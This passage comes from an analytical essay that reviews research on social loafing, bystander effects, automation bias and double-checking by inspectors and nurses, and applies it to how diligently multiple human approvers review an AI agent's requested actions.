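| Shouting, two people | 66% | 82% |
| Shouting, six people | 36% | 74% |

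Reduced effort explains nearly all of the loss in rope pulling and about half of the loss when two people shout. Latané and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the rope experiment. Students who weren't pulling stood and watched, so a man pulling alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder to impress it. The shouting experiment kept the audience the same size, and people still tried less hard in groups.

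Most of the drop in effort came with the first one or two companions. Rope pullers' effort stopped falling after the second companion, and shouters who believed they had five companions made only slightly less effort than those who believed they had one. If approvers behave similarly, adding a second approver reduces each person's diligence more than adding a third.

These losses are small enough for a second approver to remain very useful. Suppose a lone approver misses 10% of bad actions, and each of two approvers makes 82% as much effort, as the shouters did in sham pairs. In the exponential model, each then misses 15%, and together they miss 2.3%. That is more than twice the 1% they would miss at full effort, but less than a quarter of what the lone approver misses. Nobody knows whether attention to a payment request falls by the same proportion as the force of a shout, so the calculation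 shows only that loafing on this scale wouldn't make redundancy backfire.

The experiments may also exaggerate how much people slacken in groups. Each student performed both alone and in groups, and Latané and colleagues suggest that some saved their strength for the solo trials, when the experimenters could tell how well they did. An approver who always works with two colleagues has no solo approvals to save strength for. But he may have other work for which he alone gets the credit, and he might well take time from his approvals to do it.

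### When working together reduces effort

In 1993, Karau and Williams statistically combined 78 experiments in a meta-analysis. They judged loafing "moderate in magnitude and generalizable across tasks and subject populations" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*). The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people working individually try harder than the average person working collectively.

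The size of the effect depended heavily on the situation. People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual output, when the task was meaningful to them, when they expected their co-workers to do badly, and when their contribution didn't duplicate anyone else's. Schimmel and Daniel cite a 1981 experiment by Williams and colleagues in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* as evidence that people loaf much less if they believe their efforts are identifiable.

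Approvals usually carry a name, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a name doesn't show how carefully that person looked. If one request in 100 is bad, an approver who signs everything unread is right 99 times out of 100. The organisation could be unable to tell this person from a diligent colleague for months, especially if the colleague refuses the bad requests.

Karau and Williams explained their findings with the collective effort model, which describes motivation as a chain of expectations. People work hard in a group if they expect that

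1. more effort will improve their own performance,
2. their own performance will improve the group's performance,
3. the group's performance will bring the group a better result, and
4. the group's result will bring them something they value, such as money, praise or satisfaction.

Each expectation depends on the one before it, so weakening any of them can remove the reason to try. A unanimity rule weakens the second, the expectation that finding a fault will change the outcome. Careful reading still reveals faults, a refusal still stops the action, and the approver may care a great deal about the outcome. But while every fault a lone approver finds would otherwise have got through, a colleague might have caught it anyway. If a colleague independently catches 90% of faults, the approver's own discovery changes the outcome only one time in ten, and careful reading is worth a tenth as much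 as it would be for a lone approver.

A unanimity rule therefore gives each approver a stronger reason to respond than to read closely. When three people must approve an action, it cannot go ahead until the third responds, and several people may be waiting for that answer. But if the other two are careful, the third approver's close reading hardly ever changes the outcome, so it can seem unnecessary.

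### Working harder because of others

The same chain suggests that people should try harder when they expect little from their partners, an idea called social compensation. *Social loafing and social compensation* (Williams and Karau, 1991) tested it in three experiments on generating ideas. The first inferred what people expected of co-workers from a questionnaire on trust. In the second and third, an experimenter's assistant posing as a co-worker announced how hard he meant to work or how good he was at the task. People who expected little from their partner worked harder collectively than people did individually, but in the third experiment this didn't happen when the task seemed unimportant.

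Expecting poor work from others can also make people work less. Simply Psychology describes experiments by Kerr in which people sharply cut their effort if they thought their partner was capable but lazy, even when the task needed that effort. Kerr's explanation, the "sucker effect", is that people don't want to do others' work for them. So an approver who notices that a senior colleague signs everything within seconds might read more carefully to compensate, or might resent doing the senior's work and stop reading too.

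Compensation probably raises effort less among approvers than it did among people generating ideas, who could make up for a partner's missing ideas by contributing more than they would have alone. Even if an approver's colleagues catch nothing, he is in the same position as someone working alone. Distrust of colleagues could therefore bring his effort back up to the solo level, but wanting to stop bad actions gives him no reason to exceed it.

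More recent reviews contradict the conclusion that groups generally reduce effort. As Torka explains in TU Dortmund's *Teamarbeit und Motivation* (2021), researchers had seldom studied losses and gains in motivation together. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more—or, less?*, combined the two lines of research in a preregistered meta-analysis of 622 effect sizes and 320,632 participants. On average, teamwork had no effect on effort. People worked harder or less hard than they did alone depending on whether their contribution seemed dispensable, whether others could evaluate it and whether they could compare themselves with teammates.

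This average doesn't refute the earlier one, because the two meta-analyses cover different mixtures of situations. An average of zero across teams that need every member and teams that need only some of them is weak evidence about three approvers who duplicate one another. The finding about dispensability does carry over to them, and both reviews support it. However, Karau and Williams found much less loafing on meaningful tasks, while Torka and colleagues expected to confirm this and didn't. An organisation would therefore be unwise to assume that approvers will look carefully just because the action is important.

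Several studies outside the laboratory have found that people can put in more effort in teams than alone. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues (2017), in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains in Action Teams*, reported evidence of such gains after reanalysing 302,576 swimming performances in individual and relay races. *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* (2018) reports similar gains from two field studies of existing work teams that compared the same people's experiences of working in a team and alone. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) argue that psychologists came to see effort losses as nearly inevitable partly because they relied so much on laboratory experiments.

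A relay team is a poor model for three approvers. Every swimmer's time counts towards the result, so a fast first leg doesn't make a slow last leg harmless. *An empirical link between motivation gain and NBA statistics* (2023) suggests that the last swimmer tries especially hard because nobody is left to make up for a bad swim. This may not hold for the last approver, because the first two have already removed nearly all the bad requests, whereas the last swimmer always has a full length to swim.

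### Whether anyone acts in an emergency

Pullers and shouters could choose how hard to try, whereas a bystander in an emergency chooses whether to act at all, much as an approver chooses whether to open the agent's log. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students take part in a discussion without seeing one another, during which one speaker appeared to have an epileptic seizure. Each participant believed that zero, one or four others could also hear it. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* explains that participants couldn't communicate with the others during the seizure or find out how they were responding. Any difference between the conditions therefore had to come from the belief that others were there.

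Of the participants who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. Oddly Psychology's *Bystander Effect* gives the same percentages but describes the last two conditions as having two and five others, apparently counting the victim.

For the victim, what matters is whether at least one person helps, just as one refusal is enough under a unanimity rule. Since the participants couldn't influence one another, their chances of not acting multiply in the same way as independent misses:

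| Listeners | Chance that each reports the seizure in time | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person's chance of acting fell by almost two-thirds, but the victim's chance of getting help barely changed. This is very close to what the exponential model predicts, in which total effort stays the same however many approvers there are. The match is partly luck, because only 13 people were in the condition with four other listeners. If one more of them had reported the seizure, the victim's estimated chance of getting help in that condition would have been 91%. If one fewer had, it would have been 73%. The results are compatible with extra bystanders moderately improving or moderately reducing the victim's chances.

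The people who did nothing were not indifferent. According to van Rossum (2019), Darley and Latané thought they were, if anything, more emotional than those who reported the seizure, and believed they had been torn about what to do until the chance to act had passed. Personality and background generally didn't predict who would help. This is a reason to doubt that an organisation could prevent diffusion of responsibility simply by choosing conscientious approvers, although one experiment with students isn't enough to establish that.

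Later research confirms that each person is less likely to help when others are present. *The bystander-effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them faster and want others' support before they step in. For approvers, this would suggest that diffusion of responsibility is less of a risk when a request is obviously catastrophic than when it looks a little odd.

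Evidence from real street conflicts is more encouraging. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot et al., 2019) examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with the finding that each individual is less likely to help when others are present. If ten bystanders each have only a 21% chance of intervening and decide independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one will. With three people, the chance is only 51%. A street crowd can be large enough to offset each member's lower likelihood of acting, but a list of three approvers is much less able to do so.

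### From students and bystanders to approvers

Darley and Latané's participants hesitated to help in an emergency, where inaction causes harm. If an approval gate holds an action until everyone has answered, an approver who hesitates in the same way only delays it. The dangerous response is to sign without reading, which is quick and pleases the person waiting. Diffusion of responsibility can encourage this as well as inaction, but the seizure experiment measured only inaction.

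Bystanders to a fight can also see that something is wrong, and only have to decide whether to act. A fault in an agent's request may be invisible until someone looks for it. Approvers who would never knowingly let an agent delete a database can still approve the deletion because each left the checking to someone else. The willingness to intervene that Philpot and colleagues recorded doesn't help when nobody has noticed the problem.

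Pulling and shouting are also additive tasks, unlike approval. Every person's effort adds to the total, so a tenth shouter still makes the group louder, but an approver who finds a fault that a colleague has already found adds nothing to the result. Since people loaf more when their contribution seems redundant, approvers have more reason to loaf than Ingham's or Latané's students did. But the students had no professional reputation to protect, and nobody was harmed if they made too little effort. Each of their efforts also lasted only a few seconds, whereas approvers may review requests for years, long enough to learn how much their colleagues catch.

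Two experiments used tasks closer to reviewing a request. In one, by Petty and others (1977) and cited by Latané and colleagues, people evaluated poems and editorials. They reported less mental effort when they were in a group of anonymous evaluators than when they alone were responsible. That shows people slackening on a task of reading and judgement, but the evaluators were anonymous, and their reports of less effort don't establish that they judged any worse.

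In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), teams of up to 32 people used messages about a typhoon to map its damage. Members of the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job. Approvers could similarly check that an invoice number has the right format and leave somebody else to decide whether to pay the supplier. The largest teams still outperformed the same number of people working separately, because they collaborated. Approvers who must judge independently would put in less effort without the benefit of collaboration.

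Asking approvers how carefully they check is unlikely to reveal a decline in diligence. Torka and colleagues found that people who worked harder in a team generally said so, but those who worked less hard didn't report a drop in effort. An approver who has begun to skim may believe that he reads every request as closely as when he was the only one signing.

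## Experiments on paired monitoring and inspection

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have run a series of experiments that resemble an approver's work more closely than rope-pulling or shouting tasks do. Participants supervised an automated system that announced each action before taking it. They could let the action go ahead or first look up the readings behind it, much as an approver can accept an agent's summary or open the log. Some participants worked alone, and others worked with a partner.

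### Pairs supervising an automated plant

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people, all but one of them students, three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. Two jobs kept them busy: ordering chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and changing the coolant in two vessels by opening and closing valves in the right order. The third was to supervise automation that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another, for example "temperature high", and announced its response. If participants did nothing, the chamber disappeared after five seconds. They could also click two buttons to see the raw readings, and had to take manual control if the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

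Participants in one group worked alone. Those in the other group each met a partner, who then sat at the next workstation behind a partition. Each partner was solely responsible for the chemicals and the coolant, but they shared responsibility for supervising the automation. They couldn't talk to each other or see what the other had checked. The experimenters told them that only the team's performance would count, so if one partner caught a fault, both would get credit.

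In 48 minutes the automation made 144 diagnoses, all of them correct. The experiment therefore measured how many diagnoses people checked, since there were no faults to catch. If anyone who looks at both readings would recognise a fault, the share of diagnoses left unchecked is the miss rate. The last two rows of the table are calculations added here for comparison:

| | Diagnoses fully checked (of 144) | Share left unchecked |
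|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 22% |
| Each partner in a pair | 84.6 | 41% |
| Both partners together | 125.0 | 13% |
| Two independent people, each checking as often as a partner did | 119.5 | 17% |
| Two independent people, each checking as often as a person alone | 137.0 | 5% |

People with a partner made 25% fewer checks than people working alone. In the exponential model, where approvers care only about the damage from a bad action, two people who would each miss 22% alone would each miss 47% as a pair, which is not far from the 41% that partners missed. In the model's terms, each partner made 58% as much effort as a person working alone, whereas people who shouted in sham pairs still made 82%. Unlike the shouters, the partners had other work they could put the saved effort into. Cymek and colleagues recorded how well the partners did that work but left the results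 out of the article, so it isn't clear whether the effort went there.

Lower effort is enough to explain the lost gain. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently, they would have left 5% of the diagnoses unchecked. At their actual rates, independent partners would have left 17% unchecked, and the real pairs left 13%. Partners showed no sign of tending to skip the same diagnoses. They may have covered for each other because the other two jobs kept them busy at different moments, but with so few pairs this could easily be luck.

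Cymek and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that social loafing can fully offset the gain from a second person. The pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked than people working alone. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), so if pairs had no real advantage, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 18% of the time. An experiment with 36 people can easily miss a real benefit of that size. The test also seems to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each partner, since its degrees of freedom imply 36 separate scores. That would make the comparison look more precise than it was.

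The trend over time is better evidence for their conclusion. Pairs did better than people working alone in the first eight minutes, but the advantage nearly vanished in most of the later periods. People working alone checked more as they gained practice, while people with partners checked slightly less. In a questionnaire afterwards, the partners said they knew they shared the responsibility. Yet they reported about as much motivation as people working alone and rated their own performance about as highly.

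*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes two earlier experiments in which people checked automation less when they had a partner. Marold (2011) found that this drop also occurred when participants heard that their partner was motivated to do well. When they heard that the partner might be slacking, they checked more to compensate. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013) compared people who worked alone, people who had an imaginary partner, and people who had an imaginary partner and expected feedback on their own monitoring. Those who had a partner but did not expect feedback checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure of the automation, but expecting feedback reduced this effect.

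The 2013 experiment couldn't show whether two people are better than one, because people working alone already checked nearly everything. Pairs had little room to do better, even if both partners tried hard.

### What the promise of feedback changes

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that used similar tasks to test the value of a second person and the effect of feedback. This time the automation did fail. People who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to matter made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. People who had a partner but expected to learn their individual results afterwards made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

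Whether a 25% fall is enough to cancel the second person's contribution depends on how many failures people find alone. If partners' misses are independent, the results are:

| Detection rate alone | Each partner's rate after a 25% fall | Detection rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% |

If lower effort is the only factor, a pair catches the same share of failures as one person when people working alone catch 89%. If they catch fewer, the pair should do better than one person, so something else must have reduced its detection rate, such as both partners tending to miss the same failures. But when the solo rate is between 80% and 95%, the expected difference is at most about four percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a small experiment. The high rates of solo checking in the earlier Berlin study make this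 range plausible. Lower effort alone could therefore explain Cymek's result.

The feedback result matches the exponential model's prediction for people who care about their own misses even when a colleague catches the fault. The promise of feedback was enough to produce this result, since nobody received any feedback until the experiment was over.

An organisation would find it harder to make the same promise. Cymek knew when the automation had failed, so could tell each person what they had missed. A manager who reviews a month of approved payments usually doesn't know which ones were wrong, and can give individual feedback only on seeded errors and on bad requests that somebody caught or that later did damage. It is also unknown whether a promise that works for an hour would still work after a year, particularly if approvers nearly always heard that they had missed nothing.

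### Checking after someone else

The Berlin partners checked at the same time, but many organisations have people check in turn. Non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as ultrasound to find flaws in a component without damaging it, often works this way. For manual ultrasonic tests on the most critical parts of nuclear plants, a German safety standard requires the plant owner and an authorised inspector to each carry out an independent inspection. Practitioners told Bertović that the two inspectors often know each other and are likely to know the results of earlier inspections. In other industries, second inspections are rare. When an inspector finds a defect, a supervisor may check the result, but usually looks only at the report.

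When two people check work in sequence, the first may relax because someone will check it later, and the second because they can see what the first found. Conte and Jacobs tested both positions by asking students to find 12 errors in a transcript-checking task. Some worked alone, and others worked before or after a fellow student, a faculty member, both, or a computer. According to Bertović's summary, people working alone made fewer errors than people in a redundant system. Participants made more errors when they thought the other part of the system was reliable, and slackened less when the experimenters could identify their work.

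Bertović's own experiments didn't find this pattern. In the first, 29 trainees and researchers in non-destructive testing searched 20 ultrasonic images for signs of defects and measured those they found. Each did the task twice, once supposedly working alone and once expecting a partner to do the same task afterwards. They performed equally well both times. On average, they missed only about one of 37 defects, so detection had almost no room to vary. They got the size of five or six wrong, which left more room for a difference in measurement, but none appeared. Doing both conditions in one session may have hidden an effect, because participants could have repeated their routine.

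In the second experiment, 55 people acted as the later checker and received a colleague's report with 13 mistakes: it omitted three defects, gave the wrong size for eight and listed two that didn't exist. Some participants learned that the colleague had long experience in ultrasonic testing, while the others learned nothing about the colleague. Bertović expected the colleague's reputation to make checkers less careful, but it made no difference. About a third of the reported results were wrong, and most participants rated their own performance above the colleague's. The report's contents apparently influenced them more than the colleague's reputation did.

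The checkers found most of the defects missing from the report and most of its false alarms, but on average their final reports contained as many sizing errors as the one they had received. Bertović suggests that they were compensating for an unreliable partner. The results can't establish that, because nobody did the same search without a colleague's report, and even a checker making a reduced effort would improve a report this bad.

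The second of two checkers has less reason to look when the first is good. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Participants who went second and saw that the first checker made almost no errors checked less and less often. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

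### Following a nearly perfect robot

*Lean back or lean in?* replaces the first human checker with an industrial robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except in a small square that each student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. Students working alone saw unmarked boards. For the others, the researchers marked defects in advance and used the robot as a prop, so that it appeared to have made the marks. These students had to find any defects it had missed. The researchers marked every defect in the first 240 images and left five unmarked in the last 80.

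People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average and missed 15%, while people following the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than the size of this gap suggests. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just short of the usual threshold. A one-sided test is reasonable because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the comparison still depends on five defects and 42 people.

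The students who followed the robot spent as long on each image as those working alone, and uncovered about as much of it. They also said they had worked hard and felt responsible. The circuit-board researchers think the students kept moving the mouse over the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. Studies of pilots found something similar. In one, most pilots looked at the display that showed the autopilot's current mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

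If approvers can look at a document without taking it in, records of their behaviour are a poor guide to their diligence. A log might show that an engineer had every document open for two minutes and scrolled to the end of each. That would rule out signing the documents unread, but the engineer could still have missed an obvious fault, so the detection rate is needed to judge whether the reading did any good.

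The students may have become less attentive because they had a partner, or because they had found nothing for more than an hour. Those working alone found new defects throughout the session, while those following the robot saw 240 images without a single unmarked defect and would have had reason to expect none in the rest. The design can't separate the two causes. They also occur together in a sequence of approvals, since a careful first approver leaves the second with few faults to find. Individual feedback might help if the cause is lost motivation, whereas seeded errors would also give the second approver something to find.

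Even with this lapse, the robot and a student together missed far fewer defects than a student alone. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and the student found about three more, leaving fewer than two. Students working alone found about 80% and missed 19. A fully attentive second checker would have left just under one, so inattention roughly doubled the number of defects that both checks missed, though the overall miss rate stayed below 2%. That calculation assumes that nobody removed a correct mark, and it depends on the robot's accuracy, which didn't fall when it had a partner.

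At least one experiment with a robot partner found no loss in performance. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone, with another person or with a robot, and found no difference in how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made. But the task was additive, so each partner's work added to the total instead of duplicating the other's.

### Two-person crews and automation bias

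Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. Crews and individuals were equally likely to make omission errors, in which they overlooked a problem that an automated aid had failed to announce, and commission errors, in which they followed a wrong instruction from the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

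A report to NASA, Skitka's *Automation*, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment. Of the 144 students, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. The aid gave six opportunities for each kind of error. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, with no significant difference between those working in pairs and those working alone.

In each two-person crew, both students were responsible for watching the instruments. If each had missed 31% of the unannounced events, the overall average, and their misses had been independent, a crew would have missed about 10%. For lower effort alone to raise the crew's miss rate back to 31%, each student would have had to miss 56%. The experiment didn't measure how closely each student watched, so this can't be checked.

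Other features of the task could also have held the crews back. Only the student acting as pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and on noticing an out-of-range gauge would have had to tell the pilot within ten seconds, before it returned to normal. Skitka's co-pilot also could not block an action and had to persuade the pilot, whereas under a unanimity rule a second approver who sees that the agent is wrong can refuse. The result is therefore better evidence about crews with one decision-maker than about several people who must each consent.

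Skitka also tested whether training and prompts could prevent the errors. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "verify" with each instruction. Participants who were taught beforehand about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. None of these measures reduced omission errors. It seems easier to teach people to doubt a wrong instruction than to get them to look for a problem they haven't been alerted to.

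In a separate experiment in the same report, students working alone missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events with the aid and 0.18 without it. Students with the aid were able to notice the events but had stopped looking for them because the aid usually announced them. Both people in a crew could stop looking for the same reason, and then the second person wouldn't make up for the first person's lost vigilance.

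### Independent and collaborative pairs

Studies outside Berlin and Skitka's laboratory have also failed to find an advantage for pairs. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare and found nine. Two concerned aviation, three chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological studies of proofreading or visual search. Most were of fair quality. According to the review, two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the studies.

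Nine studies are few for a practice that high-risk industries have relied on for decades. They also can't establish that a second person is useless, because a study can be too small to detect a benefit. The 2016 Berlin experiment was too small to do so, even though its pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked. Cymek also found in 2018 that pairs were superior when each person expected individual feedback, so it would be wrong to say that they never were. The review is better evidence that organisations have adopted double-checking without testing it than that double-checking doesn't work.

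Some of the same researchers later compared two ways of checking in pairs. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Because all the participants worked in pairs, the experiment does not show whether either method is better than one person checking alone.

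Accuracy was also higher on tasks that required matching one piece of information with another than on tasks that required analysis. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Approving a payment usually involves both matching and analysis, so organisations that test their approvers only on matching are likely to overestimate how well they do on analysis.

Independence doesn't prevent loafing, however. The partners in the simulated chemical plant couldn't see each other's checks or talk to each other, but they still checked 25% less simply because they knew they had a partner. Hiding an earlier verdict stops the next approver from copying it and from gradually discovering that the first approver is nearly always right. It doesn't give either of them a reason to work as hard as they would alone. Individual feedback does, but it can't stop a colleague's confident explanation from misleading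 a diligent approver. The experiments suggest that an organisation would need both independence and individual feedback.

However, hiding the result makes the second inspector repeat the whole search, which takes longer and may be tedious enough to reduce attention. The student who followed the robot could instead have ignored the marked defects and concentrated on the rest of the board. None of these experiments compared hidden and visible results over the same total working time.

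### Students, short sessions and observers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or trainee. The students in the circuit-board experiment all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, so some may have already known about social loafing. Bertović's participants were training or working in the field they were tested on, and showed no loss of effort. This might be because many were interested in the task and saw it as useful for their careers, or because of weaknesses in the experiment's design. Professional experience doesn't seem to remove automation bias, since a companion to Skitka's experiment found it among pilots in two-person crews, although it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

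Being observed probably makes people more careful. In a study by Gaal and colleagues that Bertović recounts, experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have inspected much faster, because they feared their superiors would judge them on the results. Once the researchers assured them of anonymity, they worked much as they usually did. Laboratory participants who suspect someone is recording their performance may likewise check carefully even when they have a partner. If so, the experiments underestimate how much people slacken at work. Bertović avoided this problem by making participants anonymous, but that made the task less realistic in another way, since working inspectors sign their reports.

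The sessions lasted between half an hour and about two hours. In the 2016 experiment, the gap between people alone and people with partners widened within 48 minutes. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that Cymek and colleagues expect a greater loss of motivation on long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek says that testing this prediction would require experiments with skilled workers in real workplaces.

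Low stakes could bias the results in the opposite direction. Nobody would have been hurt if the simulated plant had overheated, so participants had little to lose by relying on a partner. A nurse who gives the wrong drug or an engineer who approves the deletion of a database has a strong reason to check, even if someone else is checking too. On the other hand, faults were far more common in some of these experiments than they are likely to be among an agent's requests. A third of the results in Bertović's faulty report were wrong, while a working approver might see one bad request in several hundred and would have much less to keep them alert.

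Conte and Jacobs had some students work with both a fellow student and a faculty member. The Berlin experiments, Bertović's and Skitka's used at most two checkers, so they offer no direct evidence about what a third approver adds. In the rope-pulling and shouting experiments, most of the drop in effort came with the first one or two companions, so a third approver may harm the others' diligence less than the second did. But a third approver who follows two good ones will have almost nothing left to find, much like the students who followed the robot.

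## Trials comparing one nurse with two

Nurses have more at stake than the students who supervised a simulated chemical plant, because a drug error can kill a patient. Where a hospital requires two nurses to check a dose, either can stop it, so the two work under a unanimity rule. Researchers have compared pairs of nurses with single nurses both on real wards, where the researchers have to find out afterwards which doses were wrong, and in simulations, where they plant the errors themselves.

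### Three wards in New South Wales

Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared checking by one nurse with checking by two in a crossover trial, in which the same wards use each method in turn. The trial ran on three wards of a geriatric unit in New South Wales, in two periods of 23 weeks each. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) reports 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. This was the only randomised trial in a clinical setting when Alsulami (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Double checking the administration of medicines*.

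The second nurse apparently prevented 29% of the errors. The difference was statistically significant, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the single-check rate alone runs from 2.45 to 3.51 errors per 1,000 medications. Kruse and colleagues doubted that the difference mattered clinically. The difference was less than one error per 1,000 medications, and more than 95% of the errors were minor. They estimated that single-checking would save 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 medications and did not recommend double-checking.

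On those figures, preventing one error took about 20 hours of nursing time. If the second check prevented the same proportion of minor errors as of more serious ones, preventing one that was more than minor took at least 400 hours. That much time is well spent on preventing a death, but not on preventing an extra day in hospital. The trial covered only non-restricted medicines, so its conclusion may not apply to the most dangerous drugs.

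Kruse and colleagues looked for errors by auditing medication charts, which probably missed most of them. If a nurse gives the wrong tablet and signs for the right one, the chart looks correct. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, cite an estimate that 5.6% of oral doses and 35% of intravenous doses involve an error. The oral figure is almost 20 times the rate on the three wards. The settings differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The trial is therefore good evidence that a second nurse reduced the errors visible on a chart, but weak evidence about other errors.

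### Small simulations with planted errors

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly which ones nurses miss. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single-checking or double-checking in a simulated case. One planted error was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which a nurse could find only by doing the calculation. Another was a wrong vial, which a nurse could find by comparing the label with the order.

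Only 9% of the single-check pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 33% of the double-check pairs. With 43 pairs in total, that is about two pairs against seven, and the difference was not statistically significant, according to NursingCenter's summary of the research (2019). If a single check catches 9% of dosing errors, two independent checks should catch 17%. The double-check pairs did better than that, but only by three or four pairs, which could easily be chance. Double-checking was clearly better at catching the wrong vial.

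Two-thirds of the double-check pairs let the wrong dose through, which suggests that double-checking is unreliable for difficult items, whatever the exact benefit of the second nurse. An organisation that needed to stop errors of this kind would gain more from a tool that calculates the dose than from a third nurse.

In a simulation at a British children's hospital, pairs of nurses caught about as many problems as two independent checkers would. Twenty-one nurses gave medicines both alone and with a colleague, in scenarios that included prescribing errors and drugs the patient should not have had. Nurses working alone caught 49 of 76 problems (64%), and those working with a colleague caught 37 of 42 (88%). Two independent checkers who each caught 64% would together catch 87%. But the pairs faced only 42 problems, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, and the result is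 also compatible with a moderate loss of effort or some shared mistakes.

Berdot and Sabatier's commentary on the Douglass trial, *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, concludes that double-checking seems effective but calls for studies with more statistical power. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated three as good. Only one of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, and none of the 13 examined whether it reduced harm to patients.

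### A larger trial of independent checks

Westbrook (2026) writes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that a trial she led, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026, was the first to test whether nurses detect more errors when they check independently. The trial ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, two in each simulation. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in which each nurse separately verified the patient, drug, dose, route and time. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

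Single checks detected 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks detected 77.7%, a relative increase of 17%. A statistical model that adjusts for other differences gives a smaller improvement of 11% (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%). Independent double-checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The effect of independent double-checks differed sharply between early-career and experienced nurses. Working alone, nurses with less than five years of clinical experience caught 73.0% of errors, compared with 63.2% for their experienced colleagues. With double-checks, the early-career nurses caught 67.0%, which was not a significant change, while the experienced nurses caught 82.5%. After adjustment, the effect was between a 14% loss and an 11% gain for early-career nurses, and between an 11% and a 44% gain for experienced nurses.

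The early-career nurses seem to have supplied a little under a third of the data, so their result is the less certain of the two. It isn't clear why pairing failed to help them. A junior nurse who doubts a dose may give way to a senior colleague, and a senior nurse quoted by Ramasamy and colleagues recalled telling new graduates who wanted a double-check to "just trust me on this one". New nurses may also follow each step of a check more strictly when nobody else will repeat it.

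The nurses who caught the most errors alone caught the fewest with a partner. An organisation that selects approvers by testing them individually could therefore pick the wrong people. It would learn more by planting errors in requests that go through the full set of approvals.

### What the first checker missed

The researchers also looked for social loafing directly by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone with how many they caught as the first checker of a pair. The first checker has no earlier result to rely on, so if she catches fewer errors than she does alone, the likely reason is that she knows someone will check after her. The early-career nurses caught 73% of errors alone, which was 26% more than they caught as first checkers, implying a rate of about 58% as first checkers.

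In an Australian hospital that Ramasamy and colleagues discuss, nurses who had changed to single-checking said they took even greater care when checking alone because they knew they were solely responsible. Their account fits the first checkers' results, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors.

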